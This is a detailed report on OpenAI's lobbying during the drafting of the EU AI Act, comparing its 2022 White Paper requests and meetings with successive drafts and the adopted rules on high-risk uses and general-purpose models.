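# OpenAI's influence on the final text of the EU AI Act

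## How the AI Act was made and how OpenAI took part

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, amended it heavily and adopted it in 2024. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, lobbied on the text during those years, and journalists, researchers and campaign groups disagree about how much it influenced the final version.

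The debate over OpenAI's influence grew quickly in June 2023, when TIME magazine published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was then touring world capitals and publicly calling for global rules on AI. In May he had urged the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful systems. But Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests showed that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials for lighter duties on its own products. The main document was a seven-page White Paper proposing amendments, which OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, read it for TIME and concluded, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI said that EU policymakers had requested its comments and that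 it supported their goal of safe AI tools.

Chander was judging a draft. The text that Perrigo called final was the position Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, before six months of negotiation with the Council. Dates also matter to the charge that OpenAI said one thing and asked for another. The White Paper is about GPT-3, an earlier language model, and predates both ChatGPT and Altman's tour. A company can, without contradicting itself, want licences for very powerful future systems and object to strict product rules for a text generator it already sells. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said OpenAI boasted of its safeguards and then refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

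### A law built around uses

The Commission's proposal regulated what people do with AI. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It places most of its requirements on high-risk uses, some transparency duties on limited-risk uses, and no specific obligations on everything else. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, for example, but a spam filter is not. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses, in fields such as recruitment and education. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system in its own work.

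High-risk status brings heavy obligations, most of which fall on the provider. The provider has to manage risks for as long as the system is in use, check its training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Before the system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The drafts of 2022 required a new assessment after every "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. OpenAI wrote in the White Paper that this repetition was itself a worry for a company that continually adjusts its models.

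A language model has no single intended purpose. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a report, draft a job advertisement or rank the applicants, and only ranking applicants is plainly a high-risk use. The 2021 proposal had no category for a product with such varied uses. It mentioned chatbots only to give them minimum transparency obligations, as Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) noted.

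Legislators could fill the gap in several ways, each of which placed the burden on a different party. They could regulate only the firm that puts a model to a high-risk use, as Microsoft and Google wanted. They could treat every general-purpose system as high-risk because some customer might use it that way, which OpenAI feared. Or they could write separate rules for the models themselves. The adopted text does this, though the institutions took more than two years to settle on it.

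### The sequence of drafts

Parliament and the Council each amend a Commission proposal, then settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that the Commission also joins. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency drafts the Council's compromise texts, so several "Council drafts" appeared before the Council had a position. Accounts of the sequence come from Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*; from *Byte by byte*, a critical study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying; and from the White Paper, which cites the drafts it responds to.

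| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | No rules of its own | Gstrein and colleagues |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency of the Council | First suggestion of separate treatment | Uuk |
| 20 April 2022 | Draft report of Parliament's lead committees | High-risk status for systems whose text could falsely pass as human | OpenAI |
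| 15 June 2022 | French presidency draft | Duties for general-purpose systems, with an exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses | OpenAI |
| 15 July 2022 | Czech presidency draft | New power for the Commission to delete entries from Annex III | OpenAI |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems, with the details left to the Commission | Corporate Europe Observatory |
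| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for "foundation models", without automatic high-risk status | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| 8 December 2023 | Trilogue deal | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones for models with systemic risk | Uuk |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Votes of Parliament and Council | Adoption of the deal | Gstrein and colleagues |

The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

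The gap in the proposal was already known when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the Council settled its position. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and a common version of this history says it took the negotiators by surprise. But according to Uuk, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and other groups had pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped to lobby for the rules on general-purpose models, so he has a stake in this account. The Slovenian and French drafts still support it, since both came before ChatGPT.

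ChatGPT intensified the debate. By March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were proposing high-risk status for systems that produce complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk. Parliament dropped the idea and in June adopted a separate category for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy challenged Parliament's approach in the trilogue that autumn, and the negotiators reached a deal only after a session of about 36 hours.

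The adopted text regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, inform the developers who build on it, keep a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models carry systemic risk. The systemic-risk tier covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers in this tier must also test their models for dangerous weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice under Article 56. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025,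 but the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### OpenAI's contacts with EU officials

OpenAI's recorded meetings begin about a year after the proposal. Perrigo reports that three employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, but there was at least one earlier exchange. *Exchanges with OpenAI*, a set of files that the Commission department responsible for the Act released at Margarida da Silva's request, includes a report of a meeting on 13 April 2022 and another dated 16 June. The files also include feedback to the consultation on the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which preceded the proposal, so the company may have been in touch even earlier.

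The June meeting took place one day after the date on the French draft. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo quotes, OpenAI wanted officials to clarify the risk framework and tell it how it could help. Its staff "were concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". An anonymous Commission official who knew of the exchange remembered that the staff expressed a general fear of overregulation but made no concrete demand. The official said they did not argue that their safety work entitled the company to lighter rules or explain what good regulation would look like.

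The White Paper supplied the missing detail three months later, with suggested wording on general-purpose systems, generated content, safety updates and the uses in Annex III. It responded to the drafts of April, June and July 2022, and reached officials before the Council had settled its position and nine months before Parliament settled its own.

After releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI also approached Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the company had shown her what the chatbot could do, assured her it was doing all it could for safety, and asked for "flexibility". On 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission in a meeting with Roberto Viola, the head of the department responsible for the Act. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which meant releasing a model and adjusting it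 based on how people use it. The company also told officials that instructions could make the model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had already found ways around such refusals.

Altman's best-known intervention was a public remark in London, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* dates to 24 May 2023. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating" in the EU, and added that he had many criticisms of the text. Many people took this as a threat, although it was conditional. Two days after the remark, having met European leaders, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The remark had no visible effect on Parliament, which approved its own duties for foundation models three weeks after he made it.

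OpenAI continued to have access to the Commission. Files released to Henning (2023), *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, show that the company met members of competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet on 31 May 2023. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen met Altman at about the same time, according to Goyal (2023), *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'*. In September, OpenAI was hiring for a new Dublin office, including a policy lead for Ireland, and Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) presented this as a change of tactics.

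For most of the negotiation, OpenAI had little permanent presence in the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI deepens European footprint with new hubs in Paris, Brussels* (2024) reported that the company announced a Brussels office on 9 October 2024, after the Act had become law. The Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) dates OpenAI's first entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists to 12 April 2024. OpenAI is also in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their budgets. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, gives its registration number as 672219746759-76, but the number doesn't show when OpenAI joined or what it spent during the negotiation. For comparison, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) lists declared annual budgets of more than €10 million for Meta and €7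 million for Microsoft, and warns that the register contains many errors.

The known meetings are a minimum. The Commission took more than six months to answer da Silva's request. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) explains that more than 1,400 Commission officials have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and the minutes, only since December 2024. Telephone calls and conversations at conferences in 2022 and 2023 may have left no record.

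### Access, attainment and influence

All of these meetings are evidence of access, since officials gave OpenAI their time and took its papers. Chander's verdict is about what political scientists call preference attainment, the degree to which an outcome matches what a lobbyist asked for, whatever the cause. Influence is a stronger claim, because it means the outcome would have been different without the lobbyist. A company can have plenty of access and no influence. It can also get everything it wanted without influence, because legislators already agreed with it or a more powerful government wanted the same thing.

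Nobody can rerun the negotiation without OpenAI, so the case for influence has to rest on indirect signs. Four checks help.

The idea of treating general-purpose AI separately was circulating in the Council in November 2021, five months before OpenAI's first recorded meeting with the Commission, so the company is unlikely to have been its source. Parliament's 2023 decision not to make such systems high-risk by default came after OpenAI's request. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the new category of foundation models, but supporting an idea is weaker evidence of influence than proposing it.

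Almost any software company could have made a general request to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A distinctive phrase or unusual exemption that appeared first in the White Paper and later in the law would be much stronger evidence of OpenAI's influence. Because OpenAI proposed replacement clauses, a reader can compare its wording with the law's line by line.

Microsoft and Google also wanted the burden to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, and both had far more experience of lobbying in Brussels. When several large companies make the same demand, its success is weak evidence of any one company's influence. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so the two were hardly independent, and OpenAI may have benefited from changes that Microsoft won on its own.

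Requests that legislators refused also matter in judging OpenAI's influence, because a list of successes alone would make any lobbyist look powerful. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it argued for rules on the risks of applications rather than on the technology. The adopted Act nevertheless places duties on the models. A refusal does not necessarily show weak influence, since lobbyists sometimes ask for more than they expect to get.

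The checks work best on written requests and published drafts. They would miss a proposal that an official dropped after a meeting, before anyone wrote it down.

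## OpenAI's 2022 requests compared with the adopted law

OpenAI made five requests in the White Paper. It objected to four sets of draft clauses and suggested alternatives, and it endorsed a clause that the Czech presidency had already drafted. The adopted law meets two of the requests in full and three in part, but it contains none of OpenAI's alternative clauses verbatim.

| Subject | Draft clause in 2022 | OpenAI's proposal | Adopted law | Verdict |
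|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Article 4c: no exemption for a provider with "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse | Exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses, assess misuse and mitigate it | Article 25: whoever makes a system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Separate duties for models | Partly met |
| Generated text and deepfakes | New Annex III entry: high-risk | Labelling duties only | No such entry. Labelling under Article 50 | Met |
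| Safety updates | Article 3(23): new assessment after any change that affects compliance | Exception for changes that reduce risk | Articles 3(23) and 43(4): exception for changes planned in advance | Partly met |
| Education and employment | Annex III, points 3 and 4: broad entries | Only systems that make decisions or evaluate performance | Broad entries, with an exemption in Article 6(3) | Partly met |
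| Deleting high-risk uses | Article 7(3): the Commission may delete entries | Keep this power | Article 7(3): the Commission may delete entries on two conditions | Met |

### General-purpose systems

Under the French presidency's draft of June 2022, a provider of a general-purpose system was exempt from the new duties if its instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption but objected to the misuse condition. The condition could discourage providers from studying misuse, because what they learned could disqualify them. OpenAI wanted the exemption to depend instead on whether the provider periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against the risks it found.

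The argument has some merit, but OpenAI's wording would have made the exemption much easier to keep. A provider could have known that misuse was likely and stayed exempt, as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable".

The Council didn't accept the change. It adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (European Sources Online), about three months after OpenAI sent the White Paper to Council officials. Article 4c of that position kept the "sufficient reasons" proviso and required any exclusion of high-risk uses to be made in good faith.

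The proviso disappeared only later, when the negotiators replaced the Council's scheme with separate duties for general-purpose models. Part of the idea survives in Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the value chain. In the text the Council published in 2024, a company that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the provider's obligations. The original provider has to supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be converted to high-risk use.

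That statement is subject to neither the Council's misuse test nor OpenAI's. In this respect, Article 25(2) is more lenient than the clause OpenAI proposed, though it removes a smaller burden. Some obligations also remain, because Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a system or component for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access it will provide.

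The Commission's 2021 proposal already shifted the provider's duties to a company that substantially modified a high-risk system. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's commentary, described broader value-chain rules in the draft of summer 2023. Legislators amended Article 25 again in July 2026, two years after adoption. The current version, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, expressly exempts a provider that has ruled out high-risk uses from cooperating as well as from handing over documents. The 2026 amendment has no bearing on what OpenAI achieved in 2022.

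Other organisations lobbied on general-purpose systems in the same weeks, and some asked for more than OpenAI did. On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations led by the software trade group BSA (2022) urged the EU institutions to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act entirely, arguing that the proposed obligations were virtually impossible to meet and would harm open-source development. The US government set out its position in an informal diplomatic document, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*. Open Future drew attention to it on 24 October in *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). American officials pointed out that a supplier may not know how its customers use a system, and called risk-management duties for all suppliers "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". They wanted the Act to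 separate the original manufacturer's responsibility from that of companies that build high-risk systems on its product.

Article 25 is closer to this American request than to OpenAI's clause. OpenAI had asked for less than either the associations or the US government, since it accepted duties for general-purpose systems in principle and wanted a workable exemption from them. By contrast, the AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* presented a brief by AI researchers, with more than 50 individual and institutional signatories, against any exemption for general-purpose AI.

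### Generated text and deepfakes

Parliament's draft report of April 2022 proposed a new entry in Annex III for systems whose text "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". The entry also covered audio and video that convincingly imitate real people. OpenAI feared that it would make GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E high-risk regardless of how they were used, since both could in theory produce such content. It suggested relying on Article 52, which already required people to disclose certain AI-generated content. If legislators thought that article too weak, OpenAI suggested they amend it, for example to require watermarks or a way to check whether a system had produced a particular item.

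The adopted Annex III has no entry of this kind, and Article 52 has become a longer Article 50. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose that deepfakes are AI-generated. They must do the same for generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

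OpenAI got the classification it wanted, and legislators required the kind of safeguard it had described. Leufer complained that the company boasted of its safeguards and then rejected them as a legal minimum. That criticism is unfair here, because OpenAI itself proposed a legal duty in this part of the White Paper.

There is little evidence that the White Paper caused the result. OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, but the clause came from Parliament. Six months later, Parliament's two lead negotiators were still proposing high-risk status for complex generated text, and they dropped the proposal only after other members objected. OpenAI was in contact with members of Parliament by then and may have helped persuade some of them, but a comparison of drafts can't show whether it did.

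### Safety updates

OpenAI worried that requiring a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification would delay safety improvements. It gave the example of hate speech, which changes with new social movements and may require a provider to update its system quickly. It proposed exempting changes that a provider makes for safety and does not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If harm came to light later, the provider would have to reverse the change and complete a new assessment before reintroducing it.

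OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might never need a conformity assessment. It was thinking of high-risk applications that it or its customers might build. Perrigo described conformity assessment as a potentially lengthy review by EU officials, but for most uses listed in Annex III, providers assess their own systems.

Legislators did not adopt an exception for safety. Under Article 3(23), a change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. Parliament had proposed very similar wording in June 2023. For systems that continue to learn after release, a related rule in Article 43(4) exempts changes the provider has determined in advance. That rule was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which predates OpenAI's requests.

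A provider can now describe planned updates to a hate-speech filter in its first assessment, and may then avoid a second assessment when it makes them. But an unforeseen urgent fix still requires a new assessment if it affects compliance, even when it makes the system safer. It is unclear how strictly authorities will apply this requirement. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

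### Education and employment

OpenAI agreed that systems should be high-risk if they make hiring decisions or if employers mainly rely on them to do so. Its own policy ruled out using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. But OpenAI objected to the breadth of two entries in Annex III. The employment entry mentioned "advertising vacancies", which might cover a customer's tool for writing job descriptions. The education entry covered "assessing students", which might include drafting exam questions. OpenAI's proposed wording would have limited both entries largely to systems that make decisions about people or evaluate their performance.

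The adopted list is broader than that. Point 4(a), as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, still covers systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", though its wording on advertising became narrower and now mentions only targeted job advertisements. The education point grew from two entries to four, adding systems that assess which level of education a person should receive and systems that monitor tests for cheating.

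The Commission had listed the allocation of tasks to workers as a high-risk use, but OpenAI deleted it from point 4(b) without explanation. The adopted law keeps task allocation on the list where a system bases it on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a law firm whose system assigns cases according to associates' billing hours and how quickly they answer emails.

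Most of the relief OpenAI sought came instead through a general exemption in Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
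- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- it prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

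### A tool that writes job descriptions

OpenAI's own example, a tool that drafts job descriptions, shows the effect of the exemption. Under the 2021 proposal, the tool was arguably high-risk because it helped to advertise vacancies, and every system on the list was high-risk without exception. Under OpenAI's wording, it would have fallen outside the list because it makes no decision about anyone's suitability, and its provider would not have had to document or register it.

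Under the adopted law, whether a tool that writes job descriptions is high-risk depends on what it does. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) uses almost the same case. It was published for consultation in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline for final guidelines. If a recruiter has already defined the tasks, qualifications and skills, and the tool only turns them into a description, it performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. The tool is high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general outline of the job, or if it also compares candidates' CVs with the description. The Commission reasons that a job description can strongly influence who gets the job, and that past recruitment data may carry old discrimination into new vacancies.

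OpenAI had argued that its customer's tool was harmless because a person reviewed and finalised each description. Under the Commission's reading of the law, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because classification depends on the system's task. A tool built on a language model might well suggest qualifications as it writes. It would then be high-risk under the Commission's reading, although OpenAI's wording would have exempted it.

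A simpler tool that polishes a job description a recruiter has finished could qualify for the exemption for improving completed human work. The Commission treats a tool as entirely outside the employment entry if it only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, using terms chosen by experts. There is a good case that the exam-question tool is preparatory, because drafting questions for a teacher to choose from does not evaluate any student.

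None of this has yet been tested in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. CERRE puts the new compliance dates in late 2027 or 2028.

### Where the exemption came from

The exemption is the strongest candidate for OpenAI's influence on the high-risk rules, because it appeared at about the right time and does much of what the company wanted. OpenAI had asked for a focus on uses with "a material impact" on a person's opportunities, and the adopted Article 6(3) turns on whether a system materially influences a decision. But the clause went through several versions, and none of them copied OpenAI's text:

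- **April 2021:** the Commission's proposal contained no exemption.
- **September 2022:** the Czech presidency's draft made a listed system high-risk only if its output was "not purely accessory" to a decision. The US government quoted this clause in its non-paper.
- **December 2022:** the Council adopted a version of the "purely accessory" test.
- **June 2023:** Parliament chose a different test, under which a listed system was high-risk if it posed a significant risk of harm. Providers claiming that theirs did not would have had to notify an authority.
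- **Autumn 2023:** the Commission drafted a list of specific conditions for the trilogue. Parliament's legal service objected that it would create legal uncertainty, but the negotiators kept the approach.

The White Paper is very unlikely to have inspired the Czech clause, because both date from September 2022 and the clause may be older. American officials thanked the presidency for changes that would "further clarify" the phrase "not purely accessory", which suggests that an earlier draft had used it. The White Paper doesn't mention Article 6(3), although it comments on other parts of the Czech text of July 2022. Its arguments may still have helped officials defend the clause.

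The US government, like OpenAI, pressed for a narrower high-risk category. It wanted authorities to assess each system individually, considering the likelihood and severity of its effects, and asked for an appeals process for companies that thought a system was wrongly classified. This went further than OpenAI's request to reword two entries.

### Deleting high-risk uses

OpenAI's most clearly successful request was for a power to remove uses from Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but it was also the request OpenAI influenced least. The Czech presidency had already drafted that power when OpenAI wrote to welcome it. OpenAI also wanted the Commission to be able to add new high-risk uses quickly, so it wasn't only asking for a shorter list.

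The adopted Article 7 lets the Commission add and delete high-risk uses through delegated acts, which are legal measures it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. To delete a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses significant risks and that the deletion will not lower the overall level of protection. OpenAI had called for a process with little friction, and these conditions make deletion harder. The law still includes the power OpenAI supported, but for reasons that predate the White Paper.

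### TIME's verdict

Perrigo concluded in June 2023 that OpenAI's lobbying appeared to have succeeded, because general-purpose systems were not automatically classed as high-risk, the entry on generated content had been removed, and a new exemption covered less important uses. Chander agreed, and accused the company of using AI's public benefits to disguise a financial interest in weaker rules. Leufer summarised the White Paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate". He thought the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" to exclude systems that only assist human decisions.

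OpenAI replied that the Act had "evolved substantially" since the White Paper. This was a fair point, and it also applied to TIME's comparison. The "final text" in that comparison was only Parliament's position, and negotiators had not yet rewritten the exemption and the rules for general-purpose models.

All three results that Perrigo listed survived in some form, so his conclusion about what OpenAI obtained was more accurate than his description of the text as final. Chander's "They got what they asked for" is accurate for generated content but too strong for the White Paper as a whole, because the adopted law lacks the safety exception and Annex III still contains broad entries. Leufer's remark about the exemption fits the Council's "purely accessory" test better than Parliament's test of significant harm, and the adopted article combines elements of both.

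### What the texts can and cannot show

Comparing OpenAI's requests with the adopted law measures preference attainment, or how far the law matched what OpenAI wanted, and the match was close. The comparison can also rule out some explanations. For example, the power to delete high-risk uses did not originate with OpenAI, because another party had proposed it first. The comparison doesn't support the idea that officials copied OpenAI's drafting, because the law lacks the distinctive parts of OpenAI's clauses, such as the duty to reverse a harmful safety update.

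Comparing OpenAI's requests with the adopted law cannot establish why legislators chose their wording. An official might have been convinced by an argument in the White Paper and expressed it in different words. The negotiators' own documents don't settle the question either. Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the draft agreement, includes a "Text Origin" label that credits the Commission's proposal. Such labels name the institution that proposed the text, so a sentence that an official took from a lobbyist would appear under the institution's name.

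## Records and accounts of the 2023 negotiations on general-purpose models

When OpenAI sent its White Paper in September 2022, legislators had not yet drafted duties that applied to models rather than to the systems that contain them. Parliament wrote the first set in June 2023, and the trilogue negotiators rewrote it between October and December. Company papers, leaked drafts and interviews with negotiators document much of that process, but they contain far more about Google, Microsoft and the French and German governments than about OpenAI.

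### Parliament's Article 28b

On 14 June, the European Parliament (2023) adopted amendments that included Article 28b, which applied to every provider of a foundation model. Before releasing a model, the provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to check its training data for bias, evaluate the model with help from independent experts, limit energy use, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also had to guard against illegal output, tell people that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of copyrighted training material.

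According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Stanford University researchers compared existing models with Parliament's requirements and found that providers largely fell short, especially in disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category, but this doesn't amount to support for the duties in Article 28b. A company could welcome the category as a lighter burden than high-risk status and still object to many of its requirements.

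### The October plan for "very capable" models

Spain, which held the Council presidency, offered a compromise between Parliament's and the Council's positions for the trilogue of 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, outlines the compromise's three tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have additional duties, and general-purpose systems "at scale" would form a separate group.

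The negotiators were considering having outside testers and independent auditors regularly check very capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that about ten providers would be covered, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The plan became public on 17 October, but Microsoft had already adjusted to it. In a paper dated 13 October, the company told member states that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, and the dates make that conclusion plausible.

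Google responded in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It objected to defining a tier by computing power because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in safety, and because better methods allow smaller models to match larger ones. It preferred testing what a model can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It also opposed compulsory outside testing and suggested that the Commission develop a code of practice with industry and AI experts.

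Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. In this paper, however, Google asks them to reject the group of systems "at scale". For the most capable models, it offers a performance-based definition in case negotiators insist on a tier.

### The French, German and Italian paper

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) recounts that a deal on tiers seemed close after the October trilogue. The Spanish presidency presented a draft on 5 November. Two days later, it proposed that only the Commission should enforce the duties on foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

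Several governments, including those of France and Germany, then opposed the tiers, as Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early in protest. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP a few days later that on leaving the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most, but that he now thought they were even. IAPP published his account in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

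The three governments set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a short paper from November. They argued that the risks come from applications of AI, not from the technology, so the Act should regulate general-purpose systems. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and safety testing. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first, and legislators would consider them only if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The governments explicitly opposed a two-tier system. The German AI Association (2023) endorsed their position on 30 November.

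The idea behind the Act's code of practice seems to predate this paper. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed a code in its original position, but Google had suggested one a month before the paper. The governments drew on the G7's work on voluntary principles and on an article about codes of conduct already in the draft Act.

### The drafts before the deal

The presidency circulated a new compromise to member states on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The compromise kept two tiers despite the governments' objection, but described the duties as "very limited". The negotiators had made several of these duties stricter by 6 December, the date of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

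| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency, 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the strictest duties | None: same basic duties for all models | 10^26 operations; 10,000 business users | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |
| Model evaluation | All models, with independent experts | All models | Systemic-risk tier | Systemic-risk tier |
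| Adversarial testing | No separate duty | No separate duty | Systemic-risk tier | Systemic-risk tier |
| Energy | Measure and reduce use | No duty | Systemic-risk tier reports use | Documentation of use |
| Effect of following a code | No code | Presumption of conformity | Means of demonstrating compliance | Means of demonstrating compliance |

On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on the rules for general-purpose models, including the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. They reached a deal on the wider Act the next day.

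### The adopted rules

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of business users.

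Article 53 sets duties on documentation, copyright and training data for general-purpose models. Article 55 adds stricter duties for the systemic-risk tier, including evaluating the model and assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers can use a code of practice to show compliance with either set of duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical specification. A provider that rejects the code must demonstrate another adequate way of complying, which the Commission then assesses. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office can invite providers to help write the code. The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU, or set common rules if no adequate code is ready in time.

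The final text differs greatly from the three governments' plan. The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers bind every provider, and the Commission can fine those that break them. The one-year delay before enforcement resembles the observation period the governments wanted, except that penalties become available automatically when the delay ends.

Most of Article 28b disappeared for models below the threshold. Their providers no longer have to mitigate risks to fundamental rights, check training data for bias, evaluate their models with outside experts, reduce energy use or register in the EU database. The specific duty to guard against illegal output is also gone. Copyright duties, however, expanded. Providers now need a copyright compliance policy, and their public summary must cover all training content, not only copyrighted material.

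The rewrite weakened the requirements much less for models in the systemic-risk tier. Their providers still have to evaluate them and mitigate risks, and have new duties to report incidents and conduct adversarial testing. The main relief is that providers can run the evaluations themselves, though the Commission may conduct its own and appoint independent experts to do so. The rewrite therefore helped a company like Mistral much more than it helped OpenAI.

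### The requests of Google, Microsoft and Meta

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the companies' papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Meta alone sent 134 pages, which set its wording beside the three EU institutions' versions. Researchers can use the papers to match requests with outcomes, as they can with OpenAI's White Paper.

| Request in 2023 | Company | Result |
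|---|---|---|
| No compulsory role for outside testers | Google and Microsoft | Met |
| Exemption for models not on the market | Microsoft | Largely met |
| A code of practice developed with industry | Google | Partly met: binding duties remain |
| "Energy efficiency" in place of "environmental impact" | Microsoft | Partly met: documentation of energy use |
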